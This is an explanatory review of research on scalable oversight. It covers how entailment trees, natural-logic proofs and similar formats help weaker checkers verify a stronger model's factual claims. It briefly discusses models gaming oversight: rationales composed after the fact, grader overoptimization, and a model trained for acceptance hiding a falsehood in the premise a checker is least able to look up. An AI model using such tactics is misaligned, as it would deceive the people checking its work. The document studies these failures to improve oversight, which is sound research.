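# Can structured reasoning formats let non-experts check a stronger model's factual claims?

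## What a checkable rationale has to provide

A structured reasoning format requires an AI model to set out its support for a claim in a fixed pattern, so that someone else can check each part separately. Researchers study these formats because people have to decide whether to accept answers from language models that they could not have produced themselves. AI developers face the same problem when they use people or smaller models to grade a larger model's output during training. The training version is called scalable oversight, which *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) defines as providing accurate supervision for increasingly powerful models.

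The *strong model* is the system that makes the claim. The *checker* is a person or smaller model that knows less or can do less than the strong model and must accept or reject the claim. A *rationale* is the support the strong model gives for the claim, whether or not it shows how the model reached the claim.

In an invented example, a strong model claims that the Eiffel Tower was the world's tallest structure in 1925. Its evidence is that the tower held that title from 1889 to 1930. A false version of the claim gives the year as 1935.

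### Why checking might be easier than answering

Without a rationale, the checker has to find out when the tower gained and lost the title, which is the same work as answering the question. If the rationale gives both dates, the checker only has to confirm them in a source and compare three numbers.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a case where checking saves more work. A model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Building such a schedule is hard, but an organizer can refute the claim by checking whether one speaker, Lee, can attend both of her sessions. The keynote ends at 10:30 and the panel starts at 10:15, so she can't. Accepting the claim takes more checking, because finding no overlap between two sessions doesn't rule out conflicts elsewhere in the schedule.

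Many proposals for scalable oversight assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, call this a hypothesis, and it holds unevenly. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that three leading models of the time wrote to Olympiad-level problems. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were fully correct. When the same model judged whether whole solutions were free of error, it scored 78% on a measure where guessing earns 50%. The two figures are on different scales, but they suggest that a model can passably judge work it can rarely do. Weaker models were much worse judges.

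A *structured format*, a fixed pattern that a rationale must follow so that a checker can test its parts separately, might widen the advantage. In free prose, the writer decides where to put the support and how much of it to show. A format gives each premise and step a known place, so the checker can find it or see that it is missing. Small parts are also easier to check. Comparing two schedule entries is easy, as Zhang and colleagues point out, while a long proof read in a single pass may exceed a reviewer's attention, knowledge or time. They also work out when a series of small checks is enough to justify acceptance. Training can also make reasoning easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues imposed no structure and instead trained the model against a smaller checker.

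### Four questions about one rationale

"Is this a good rationale?" runs together four questions with different answers:

- *Premise truth*: are the statements that the rationale starts from true?
- *Step validity*: does each step's conclusion follow from its stated premises?
- *Omission*: does the rationale leave out anything that would change the verdict?
- *Faithfulness*: does the rationale reflect what actually produced the model's answer?

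A rationale can meet any three of these requirements and still fail the other one. Each rationale in the table is assumed to describe how the model actually reached its answer, unless otherwise noted in the last column.

| Year claimed | Rationale | Its one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | The tower held the title from 1889 to 1940, and 1935 falls in that span. | Premise truth: the title ended in 1930. |
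| 1935 | The tower held the title from 1889 to 1930, so it held the title in 1935. | Step validity: 1935 is outside the span. |
| 1935 | The tower took the title in 1889 and still stood at full height in 1935, so it was probably still the tallest. | Omission: a taller building overtook it in 1930. |
| 1925 | The tower held the title from 1889 to 1930, and 1925 falls in that span. | Faithfulness: the model agreed because the question's wording suggested a yes, and composed the reasons afterwards. |

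The omission case depends on the word "probably". In a strict deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and no further fact can undo it, so the rationale for 1925 is safe from omission as long as its dates are right. Most everyday factual arguments are looser. A reasonable reader would draw the conclusion from what is on the page, but one more fact can overturn it. A checker who inspects the 1935 argument sentence by sentence will find nothing wrong, because the problem is a fact the argument leaves out. This happens in practice. In 2023 experiments by Michael and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, a single adviser argued for an answer, often the wrong one, to a judge who knew less. Many of the judges' mistakes arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

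Some grading schemes for fact-checking already score these faults separately. The rubric in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) deducts two points for each fact in a justification that is not in the extracted evidence, and two for each misread date, number or qualifier. It deducts one point for skipping a step between claim, evidence and label and, under a separate heading, two for ignoring important counter-evidence. None of the deductions concerns how the model arrived at its verdict.

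That last gap is defensible because whether the Eiffel Tower was the tallest structure in 1925 does not depend on what went on inside the model. A checker who has confirmed the dates can accept the claim without knowing how the model reached it. Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency". Kirchner and colleagues likewise separate whether a solution is right from how the model reasoned, and note that an output can be correct without reflecting the model's reasoning, or reflect it without being correct. Faithfulness matters more for the next question the model answers than for the one being checked. A model that agreed about 1925 because of a leading question may agree about 1935 for the same reason, and a checker could not tell this from its sound-looking rationale for 1925.

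The distinction also affects how to interpret experiments. In a *forward prediction* test, people see a rationale and guess the model's verdict. Someone who reads the table's second rationale, which contains the invalid step, will guess that the verdict favors 1935. That guess is correct, but it doesn't show that the person noticed the error. People can therefore score high on forward prediction and still be poor at judging whether claims are true.

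### Soundness and completeness

Two properties describe how well checking works as a whole. *Soundness* means that the checker rejects false claims, even when someone wrote the rationale to deceive. *Completeness* means that the checker accepts true claims with honest rationales. Both terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that studies how a powerful but untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier that the result of a hard computation is correct.

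A checker can be perfectly sound by rejecting every claim, which is useless, or perfectly complete by accepting every claim. If nine in ten claims are true, a checker who accepts them all will be right 90% of the time. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker models came close to this, marking nearly every step as correct. The published scores imply that one of them, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. To be useful, a report of checking accuracy has to give both rates, or a measure such as balanced accuracy, which averages them.

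When the checker is a person, accepting a model's wrong answer is usually called *over-reliance*. It is a failure of soundness, but an experiment that measures it on ordinary model mistakes tests only part of soundness, because nobody wrote those mistakes to get past the checker. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) makes resistance to such attempts a separate requirement. A good verifier must track the truth, take far less effort to run than producing the answer, and keep working when a model has trained specifically to win its approval. The paper argues that human raters and AI judges fail if that training goes far enough. Its main evidence is a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, who trained models against a fixed automated grader. The grader's scores kept rising while the true quality of the output peaked and then fell.

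Neither people nor language models can be perfectly sound or complete, so researchers work with weaker versions of these requirements. Zhang and colleagues allow for a human who sometimes carries out a check wrongly. Kirchner and colleagues ask that a model usually solve the problem, that the checker usually accept its correct solutions, and that the checker resist a limited set of attacks. They call outputs that meet these conditions *legible*. Legibility is measured by how accurately a checker can judge an output as correct or incorrect. Training a model to be easy to check as well as correct can make it less accurate, and this loss of accuracy is called the *legibility tax*.

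### What a proof checker has that a fact-checker lacks

In formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, checkers far weaker than the strong model already work almost perfectly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property was that a program would exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks, whereas formal verification had previously required years of expert effort.

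*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs too long for any person to read. Nobody needs to read them, because Claude wrote them for Rocq, a system whose core program, the kernel, tests each inference against a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that a language model's tendency to make things up therefore hardly matters here, since an invalid proof fails and the model has to try again. Mathematics benefits in the same way. Experts took months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas a computer can check the 13 million lines of Claude's version, presented in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

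The kernel checks whether each step of a proof is valid, but not whether the starting definitions describe the right thing. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for a company that sells verification services, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) relay an example from a test of AI systems that translate informal mathematics into formal language. The testers supplied a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45.) One system's translation specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable. A kernel would correctly accept the proof under its rules.

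People therefore still have to review the premises, though these are much shorter than the proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. About 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine definitions that a reader has to trust, or 0.4% of the proof's length. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that the trusted part of such projects is still too large and that every announcement should list exactly what it assumes.

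Factual claims are in a worse position on both counts. First, they have no agreed premises. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) surveys 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking. It reports that professional fact-checkers establish truth by reconciling a claim with a web of accepted sources, not by comparing it directly with the world. Their verdict scales also differ. One organization uses a six-point scale, another uses a five-point scale that ends in "uncheckable", and there is no agreed way to convert between them. Even the Eiffel Tower's dates as the tallest structure, which look firmer than most premises, depend on what counts as a structure and on whether a taller building takes the title when it reaches its full height or when it opens.

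Expertise does not always settle such matters. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts checked health claims from Reddit. In the final round, their agreement on whether their own clinical expertise supported a claim was −0.184, which is below chance. That round covered only five claims, so the exact figure means little, but it does not suggest that the experts shared premises.

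Factual claims also lack an exact inference checker. A program can confirm that 1925 lies between 1889 and 1930, but a person or a language model has to judge whether "held that place" means the same as "was the world's tallest structure". Kekatos and colleagues find that automated fact-checkers routinely produce justifications although the field has no stated criterion for a correct one. They propose that the evidence should entail the justification, which is in effect a requirement for step validity. In their view, most systems fail to supply a "warrant", which is a record, separate from the verdict, of what the system guaranteed and on what grounds, that someone else could check. Without that record, a reader cannot tell a confident mistake from a correct answer.

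### Four formats

A structured format lays out a factual argument partly like a proof, but in most cases a fallible checker has to do the checking that a proof assistant's kernel would do. Four formats divide that work differently.

- An *entailment tree* combines starting sentences into intermediate conclusions, and combines those in turn, until the final conclusion is the claim itself.
- A *natural-logic proof* matches phrases in the claim with phrases in the evidence, labels how each pair relates (the same meaning, a narrower one, an incompatible one), and computes the verdict from the labels by fixed rules.
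- A *list of separate claims* breaks a longer answer into short statements, such as the year the tower gained the title and the year it lost it, so that the checker can compare each with a source.
- An *answer with citations* ties each sentence to a passage that is supposed to support it.

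## Entailment trees

The starting sentences of an entailment tree are its leaves, which the writer treats as known. Each step usually combines two or three sentences into an intermediate conclusion or, at the top, into the claim itself, which researchers in this field call the hypothesis. Here is a tree for the true claim about the Eiffel Tower:

```
The Eiffel Tower was the world's tallest structure in 1925.
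├── It was the world's tallest structure from 1889 to 1930.
│   ├── It became the world's tallest structure in 1889.
│   └── The first taller structure opened in 1930.
└── 1925 falls between 1889 and 1930.
```

The tree has three leaves and two steps. A checker has to confirm the leaves and decide whether each step follows. The intermediate conclusion needs no source of its own, because it must be true if its leaves are true and the step is valid. The false claim can have a tree of exactly the same shape:

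```
The Eiffel Tower was the world's tallest structure in 1935.
├── It was the world's tallest structure from 1889 to 1940.
│   ├── It became the world's tallest structure in 1889.
│   └── The first taller structure opened in 1940.   <- false
└── 1935 falls between 1889 and 1940.
```

Both steps are valid here, so a checker who tests only the steps will accept the claim, even though the leaf with the date 1940 is false. If every step in a tree is strictly valid, a false claim must have at least one false leaf. A model trained to get its claims accepted would do best to put the falsehood in the leaf the checker is least able to look up.

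### EntailmentBank

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the format and EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 trees for grade-school science questions. Three trained student annotators built the trees, spending about 20 minutes on each, and a second annotator reviewed every step. The average tree has 7.6 sentences and 3.2 steps. (The paper's introduction gives 6.6 and 2.7, but its total of 5,881 steps fits the larger figures.) Half the trees have only one or two steps, and the longest has 17.

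The annotators had to make each step a single inference that "a person would typically infer" and include everything a young child would need to know. A typical step combines "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" with a rule about light hitting reflective objects to show that a mirror reflects light.

Dalvi and colleagues then trained T5, a language model of that period, to write such trees. When they gave it exactly the right leaves, 35% of its trees exactly matched the expert tree. This fell to 26% when they mixed in irrelevant sentences, and to 3% when the system had to find the leaves in the whole collection of facts. Exact matching is a strict test because the same leaves can often combine in more than one valid order. People who rated 50 trees from the easiest setting accepted 58% of them. Of the faulty steps the researchers examined, 41% repeated a premise. In another 47%, the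 conclusion didn't follow from the step's premises because the model had used a fact from elsewhere in its input.

### How a system builds a tree

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, built a system that works backward from the claim. One model does three jobs. It proposes premises that would support a statement, scores how likely any statement is to be true, and scores whether a set of premises supports a conclusion. The score of a one-step proof is the product

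proof score = (premise 1 score) × (premise 2 score) × (step score).

One of their examples is the claim that a suit of armor conducts electricity. Suppose the model gives this claim a direct score of only 0.60 (the numbers here are invented). It then generates two premises, that a suit of armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. If it scores the premises at 0.95 and 0.98 and the step from them to the claim at 0.97, the proof scores about 0.90. This is higher than the direct score, so the system keeps the step and tries to prove each premise the same way. It stops when further premises no longer raise the score or when it reaches a depth limit. After doing this for every answer option, it picks the option with the best proof. With four options and proofs up to three levels deep, this took about six minutes per question.

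The proof scores determine the answer, so Entailer's trees are faithful in a limited sense, although they don't show why the model scored a premise at 0.95. The bigger problem for a checker is that only the strong model has checked the premises. The training data includes proofs generated without even that self-check, when the researchers had an early version argue for wrong answers. One concluded that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The self-check filters out many such premises, but not the ones the model scores highly by mistake. Tafjord and colleagues looked at 51 questions that Entailer got wrong and the same model got right without a proof. A false premise caused a third of these errors, bad reasoning caused nearly half, and faulty questions caused the rest.

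*Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes FAME, a system that builds trees upward from the leaves. It takes the leaves from a fixed collection of science facts, so it can't invent them. At each step, a small controller model proposes fetching more facts, combining some premises, or stopping. The combination that looks best now may not be useful later, so FAME looks ahead by trying an action, scoring the resulting partial tree, and using that score to update its estimate of how good the choices leading there were. With a budget of 30 actions, this raised answer accuracy on development questions to 68%, from 59% for a version that always took the most likely next action.

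FAME scores a partial tree by averaging the mean validity of its steps with a measure of how well its highest conclusion supports the proposed answer. Because the validity of the steps is averaged, a tree with several good steps can score well despite an invalid one. A checker can't overlook that step, because one invalid step is enough to disconnect the claim from its evidence.

### Right answers on broken trees

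Three students rated trees from FAME and three other systems for 50 questions. The "Supports answer" column gives what Hong and colleagues call hypothesis faithfulness, which is whether the tree's conclusion supports the chosen answer. It doesn't measure whether the tree reflects what went on inside the model.

| System | Leaves true | Steps valid | Supports answer | Whole tree sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
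| GPT-3 | 100% | 23% | 72% | 4% |
| ChatGPT (December 2022) | 100% | 38% | 52% | 14% |
| Entailer (small version) | 73% | 48% | 82% | 24% |
| FAME | 100% | 66% | 82% | 46% |

Someone who reads only the top of a FAME tree will usually find that it supports the answer, but a third of the steps underneath don't follow. ChatGPT answered 92% of the questions correctly, but only 14% of its trees were sound, so most of its correct answers came with a defective tree.

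Broken trees usually accompany right answers, so if a checker rejects every claim that comes with one, most of the claims she rejects will be true, and the procedure fails on completeness. If she starts accepting these claims because they are usually right, she can no longer rely on the tree to catch false claims. A broken tree leaves a claim unsupported but is not evidence that it is false, so she has to ask for a better tree or check the claim some other way.

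Narrower steps help a model reason validly. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained an earlier system, *METGEN*, to perform three named types of inference: substituting one thing for another, joining two facts, and applying an if-then rule. Three student raters judged 70% of its steps valid, against 38% for a comparable model that wrote the whole tree at once. Of METGEN's steps, 2% relied on a missing premise, against 17% for the other model. The raters agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.85 for steps and 0.76 for whole trees, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

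These systems are old, and current models probably write much better trees. Newer research also automates more of the checking. *ARCHE* (2025) had ten models build reasoning trees from 70 scientific papers. A program tested each tree against structural and logical rules and triggered a correction when the tree failed. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses a model to judge whether each step's premises entail its conclusion and whether the step is a single inference. The second check matters because a step that bundles several inferences loses the main advantage of the format.

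### What a step may leave unsaid

The first Eiffel Tower tree depends heavily on the word "first". If the leaf were "A taller structure opened in 1930", most readers would still accept the step, because they would assume that nothing taller had opened earlier. A tree for the false claim can exploit the same habit. It can use the fact that a taller structure, New York's World Trade Center, opened in 1973 to conclude that the tower held the title from 1889 to 1973, a span that includes 1935. Every leaf is now true, but the step has the same form as the one from the 1930 leaf and relies on the false, unstated premise that nothing taller opened before 1973.

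Entailment trees have to leave some premises unstated, since nobody can write down everything a reader needs to know. Researchers differ on how much a step can leave out. EntailmentBank's annotators wrote for a young child. METGEN's raters marked a step as faulty if it needed one more fact from the supplied list. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) allows minor gaps that would not affect a lay person's reasoning.

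Weir and colleagues attribute the noisy labels in earlier datasets to the lack of a shared threshold. In two of these datasets, the instructions asked only whether the reasoning went wrong, and annotators gave the same label just 70% and 61% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.34 and 0.31 on a scale like kappa's. Their replacement procedure borrows from informal logic, the study of everyday argument. Raters score each premise from 1 to 5 for relevance, redundancy and, on some questions, truth. They then use a list of more than 30 conditions to score whether the premises together are sufficient. Agreement rose to 79%, or 0.53 when corrected for chance.

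That is better, but the raters were four of the paper's authors, who had developed the conditions together. Most of their remaining disagreements were mistakes, such as overlooking a flaw in the reasoning. If these raters overlook flaws in arguments with two or three premises, lay checkers will too.

One example in the study is an argument that erosion best explains why the Grand Canyon became so wide. The premises are that the canyon's landscape has changed by becoming wider, that erosion is one process that can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. All three premises got full marks for truth, and the conclusion is also true. The argument still scored only 2 out of 5 because nothing in it connects erosion to the widening. A checker who already knows the answer could easily miss this gap. Only 27% of the roughly 1,000 steps that ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote for the study reached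 the passing score of 4.

The results also show how important it is to check the premises at the leaves of the tree. On science questions, where the raters judged whether premises were true, no step supporting a wrong answer passed. On HotpotQA questions, which cover facts such as an actor's birth year, some did. Weir and colleagues didn't rate truth for these questions because they thought no audience could be expected to know such facts. For most claims worth checking, a lay checker with no access to sources can't judge whether the premises are true either.

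Weir and colleagues trained smaller models to apply their standard and used them in TREEWISE, a system that searches for trees whose leaves are supported by Wikipedia or a collection of facts. Filtering the steps more strictly also raised the system's accuracy on EntailmentBank questions from 73% to 79%.

### Steps that are only probable

Many steps support their conclusions without guaranteeing them, and a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish support from a guarantee. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025) rewrites EntailmentBank premises to support the same conclusion at probabilities from about 0.9 down to 0.1, partly by making them vaguer. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) extends graded judgments like these to video and sound.

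Sanders and Van Durme (2025), in *BONSAI*, apply the idea to whole trees. Both also worked on TREEWISE. Their system splits a claim into sub-claims, retrieves evidence for each, and has a model adjust a starting probability as it considers each piece of evidence. If a claim H amounts to A and B together, then

P(H) = P(A given B) × P(B),

with every term also conditional on the evidence. The first factor takes B as given because the two parts may be related.

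This is sound probability theory, but the product shrinks as the number of parts grows, so detailed answers score lower than simple ones. Sanders and Van Durme therefore average the leaf scores when comparing answers, though they acknowledge that an average doesn't penalize a very weak leaf enough. Suppose the three leaves of the false Eiffel Tower tree scored 0.95, 0.05 and 0.95. Their average is 0.65, which looks mildly encouraging. Their product, which is the probability that all three are true if they are independent, is about 0.05. A checker who sees only the combined score needs to know whether it is an average or a product.

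It is also unclear whose probabilities the scores should match. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked people to rate 210 inferences from 0 to 100, such as "There was an accident on the highway, so traffic was worse than usual." Each inference got 25 to 30 ratings. People agreed fairly well on conclusions that were very likely or very unlikely, but they never closely agreed that one was of medium likelihood. The averages were still stable. When new groups rated 30 of the inferences, their average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher with the original ones. Placing a doubtful step reliably on the scale therefore takes a crowd's ratings rather than a single checker's. Models don't obviously solve this, because the eight reasoning models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rarely gave middle values. A small model that did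 the same would score a doubtful step as if it were settled.

### Are short steps easy for non-experts?

The case for entailment trees assumes that people are good at judging whether a text supports a statement. The most direct evidence comes from *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which compared people with GPT-4 on 1,000 items from ten datasets. For each item, both judged whether a short text supported a statement. Overall, people scored 0.73 and GPT-4 scored 0.75 on macro-F1, which weights the "supported" and "not supported" labels equally and has a maximum of 1. On Entailer's short science proofs, people scored 0.91 and GPT-4 scored 0.80.

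Sanyal and colleagues then sorted 400 items by type of inference, using the four datasets where people and GPT-4 differed most.

| What the inference requires | Share of items | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| One simple step | about 25% | People, by a small margin |
| Several steps | about 20% | GPT-4, clearly |
| Unstated general or everyday knowledge | about 30% | Roughly equal |
| Unstated details of the particular situation | about 25% | Roughly equal |

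This pattern favors trees, since they replace multi-step inferences that people handle badly with single steps they handle well. But the 0.91 score overstates what an ordinary checker could do. Sanyal and colleagues tested 400 online workers on ten questions and kept the 100 who scored above 70%, then kept 35 of those after a second test. Each answer was the majority verdict of three people. The "correct" labels for Entailer's proofs also came partly from an earlier crowd's majority vote, so the score partly measures whether one crowd agrees with another.

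One item shows how this might make people look more accurate than they are. The premises were that an iron oxide can be made from oxygen and rust, and that oxygen and rust are gases at room temperature. The conclusion was that two elements that are gases at room temperature can combine into an iron oxide. People accepted the step, which matched the official label, and GPT-4 rejected it. But rust is not an element, and neither premise includes the claim that it is, so GPT-4's answer was defensible. GPT-4 may also have rejected the step because rust is not a gas. The researchers told people to assume that the premises were true, while GPT-4's prompt only asked whether the hypothesis was correct given the premise. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) studies this confusion directly.

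Small models can also act as checkers, with mixed results. Entailer's 11-billion-parameter model matched people's score of 0.91 on its proofs, but it had trained on that kind of data. Under Weir and colleagues' stricter standard, GPT-4 accepted 90% of the good steps for science questions, but only 55% of the steps it accepted were good. For a specially trained small model, 68% of the accepted steps were good, but it accepted only 57% of the good steps. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) reports higher scores for GPT-4o-mini on trees with three sources and a depth of three. Its ARES method reached an F1 of 0.94 at detecting unsound steps, compared with 0.88 for using the model as a judge, though the margins of error overlap.

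None of these studies measured how accurately lay people can tell true claims from false ones by reading the trees. Sanyal and colleagues tested whether steps were valid but assumed the premises were true. The students who evaluated FAME rated its trees but not the claims. Tafjord and colleagues asked people about both premises and steps, with encouraging results. Raters found that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and that about 90% of the premises were correct. But the six raters came from the researchers' own institute and saw only one-step proofs of correct answers, so the study didn't test whether they could detect false claims.

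## Natural-logic proofs

With an entailment tree, the checker has to judge whether each step follows. A natural-logic proof replaces part of that judgment with a fixed rule that computes the verdict from the labels on matched phrases.

The labels come from *An extended model of natural logic* (2009). MacCartney and Manning wanted to reason about ordinary sentences without first translating them into logical notation. Translation often fails, and they cite a system that relied on it and found a proof for less than 4% of the problems in a standard test. Their method edits the evidence until it becomes the claim. To get from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle", it replaces "cat" with "dog", inserts "not", and narrows "dog" to "poodle". Each edit has one of seven labels, and together the labels show that the claim follows from the evidence.

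Later fact-checking systems use six of these labels and treat the seventh, which is rare, as independence. The last two columns show how each label changes the verdict.

| Relation | Evidence → claim | If supported so far | If refuted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence: same meaning | sofa → couch | supported | refuted |
| Forward entailment: the claim is broader | crow → bird | supported | not enough information |
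| Reverse entailment: the claim is narrower | European → French | not enough information | refuted |
| Negation: exactly one of the two applies | human → nonhuman | refuted | supported |
| Alternation: at most one applies, perhaps neither | cat → dog | refuted | not enough information |
| Independence: none of the above | hungry → hippo | not enough information | not enough information |

The columns describe a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state according to its next input. Angeli and Manning (2014) showed in *NaturalLI* that three states are enough. The machine starts at "supported", takes the labels one at a time, and outputs its final state. Once it enters "not enough information", it stays there.

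Forward entailment turns "refuted" into "not enough information" because evidence that Stimpy is a cat refutes "Stimpy is a dog" but not the broader "Stimpy is an animal". Two alternations in a row also give "not enough information", because going from "cat" to "dog" to "bird" ends in a false statement, while going from "cat" to "dog" and back to "cat" ends in a true one.

The right label can also depend on the surrounding words. Narrowing "dog" to "poodle" normally goes beyond the evidence, but after "not" it is safe, since anything that isn't a dog isn't a poodle. MacCartney and Manning adjust each label for its context before combining it with the others.

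### The Eiffel Tower, state by state

Suppose the evidence is the sentence "The Eiffel Tower was the world's tallest structure from 1889 to 1930." The proof for the true claim that it was the tallest in 1925 has the same first two rows as the proof for the false claim that it was the tallest in 1935.

| Claim phrase | Evidence phrase | Relation | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower | The Eiffel Tower | equivalence | supported |
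| was the world's tallest structure | was the world's tallest structure | equivalence | supported |
| *True claim:* in 1925 | from 1889 to 1930 | forward entailment | supported |
| *False claim:* in 1935 | from 1889 to 1930 | alternation | refuted |

The label for 1925 is forward entailment because holding the title throughout the period includes holding it in 1925. The label for 1935 is alternation because the evidence implies that the title ended in 1930.

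Only the last label distinguishes the two claims, and the model has to compare the years to choose it. The automaton will output "supported" if the model wrongly chooses forward entailment for 1935, or if the label is right but the source wrongly gives 1940 as the end of the period. The automaton guarantees only that the verdict follows from the labels by a known rule, so a checker still has to confirm the labels and decide whether to trust the evidence.

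### How systems write the proofs

In *ProoFVer*, Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021) trained a language model to write the whole proof. The model receives a claim and five sentences retrieved from Wikipedia. It copies the next phrase of the claim, pairs it with a phrase copied from the evidence, and adds the relation between the two, repeating this until the claim ends. The software blocks any word that would break the pattern, so the model can't invent evidence or skip part of the claim.

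The training data was FEVER, a set of about 145,000 claims that annotators had made by altering facts from Wikipedia. A program generated the proofs for these claims. It matched the phrases, looked up relations in dictionaries and databases, and then filled the gaps with labels that would lead the automaton to the known verdict. For 94% of the claims, this left two possible sequences of labels, and the researchers chose between them using records of how the annotators had altered each fact. When they chose arbitrarily instead, the trained system's accuracy on development claims fell from 80% to 58%.

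*QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023) needed only 32 claims with handwritten proofs. The system asks a language model yes-or-no questions about each pair of phrases, such as whether they are paraphrases or whether one excludes the other. It picks the relation with the most confident "yes", or independence if every answer is "no". It also tries several ways of dividing the claim. For example, "was incapable" and "of writing" are hard to label separately, but together they clearly conflict with "She also wrote four books".

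QA-NatVer then chooses among the resulting proofs by adding the model's average confidence in a proof's labels to its confidence in the proof's verdict, judged directly from the claim and evidence. Krishna and colleagues call ProoFVer "faithful by construction" because its verdict depends only on the displayed labels, as does QA-NatVer's. But in QA-NatVer, the model's direct judgment of the verdict also helps determine which proof the reader sees. Without that second score, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 60.3%.

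### Right verdicts from wrong labels

A proof can reach the right verdict with the wrong labels, just as an entailment tree can support a right answer with invalid steps. Aly and colleagues had three raters judge each of 114 labels from QA-NatVer's and ProoFVer's proofs for 20 claims on which the two systems gave the same verdicts. The raters judged 87.8% of QA-NatVer's labels correct, but only 63.4% of ProoFVer's. Even when the claim and the evidence contained identical phrases, ProoFVer gave the wrong relation 16% of the time. The researchers suspect that ProoFVer learned shortcuts to the right verdict from its automatically built training proofs. This is plausible because the program that built those proofs selected some labels because they led to the right verdict.

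Labels that each look right can still produce a wrong verdict. Krishna and colleagues give the example of a false claim that the television series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy", when the evidence describes it as a comedy drama. ProoFVer labeled both "neither a drama" and "nor comedy" as negations of the evidence. The first label moved the automaton to "refuted" and the second moved it back to "supported".

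Another claim was that the song "Hot Right Now" "is mistakenly attributed" to DJ Fresh, who did release it. ProoFVer gave the same labels as it would have without the word "mistakenly", and the automaton again output "supported". In effect, the system had proved a different claim. Kekatos and colleagues call this kind of result a "confidently wrong certificate", meaning a valid derivation that answers the wrong question.

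### Accuracy beside unconstrained systems

*TabVer* (Aly and Vlachos, 2024) extends natural-logic proofs to tables by adding arithmetic. To check whether a Spanish district has a population "larger than 12,000", the system adds up its towns' populations, gets 12,238, and labels how the two figures relate. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) introduces Zero-NatVer, which prompts an ordinary chat model and needs no special training or example proofs.

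The table compares the verdict accuracy of these systems with that of unconstrained systems of the time, which gave a verdict without a proof.

| Test | Natural-logic system | Unconstrained system |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, full training set | ProoFVer: 79.3% | CorefBERT: 76.0% |
| FEVER, 32 training claims | QA-NatVer: 64.0% | T-Few: 59.4% |
| Wikipedia tables, 64 training claims | TabVer: 71.4% | Mistral classifier: 68.0% |
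| Four English datasets, no training claims | Zero-NatVer: 59.9% | Llama 3 8B, asked directly: 62.7% |

The first three rows show no loss of accuracy, but the systems differed in more than their format. ProoFVer, for example, used a different base model from CorefBERT and was trained on the extra annotation records. When Krishna and colleagues gave ProoFVer a stronger system's evidence retriever, it beat that system by only 0.3 points. TabVer's 71.4% is also less impressive than it looks, because always answering "refuted" would have scored 61.7%.

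The last row is the cleanest comparison because both methods used the same model. Requiring a proof lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on average. Accuracy fell by about 8 points on public-health claims and 7 on climate claims, but rose by 1 point on scientific claims and 3 on claims that require combining several facts. Strong and colleagues suspect that Llama had already seen some of these datasets in training, which would favor direct answers.

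Results in other languages were also mixed. Zero-NatVer was about a point better than direct answers in Danish, a point worse in Russian and Ukrainian, and nearly 7 points worse in Arabic. In Chinese it scored 53%, compared with 24% for direct answers. On a task with three possible verdicts, a score as low as 24% suggests a problem with the direct prompt.

Some of Zero-NatVer's accuracy comes from reasoning that its proofs don't show. In one example, the claim is that *Oliver Twist* "was published before" *The Pickwick Papers*. While matching this phrase with the publication dates, 1837 and 1836, the model also writes a short explanation of why the phrase and the dates conflict. The system searches this explanation for words that signal support or refutation and uses them to narrow the choice of labels. Accuracy drops by nearly 7 points without these signals, but the proof doesn't include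 the explanation they come from.

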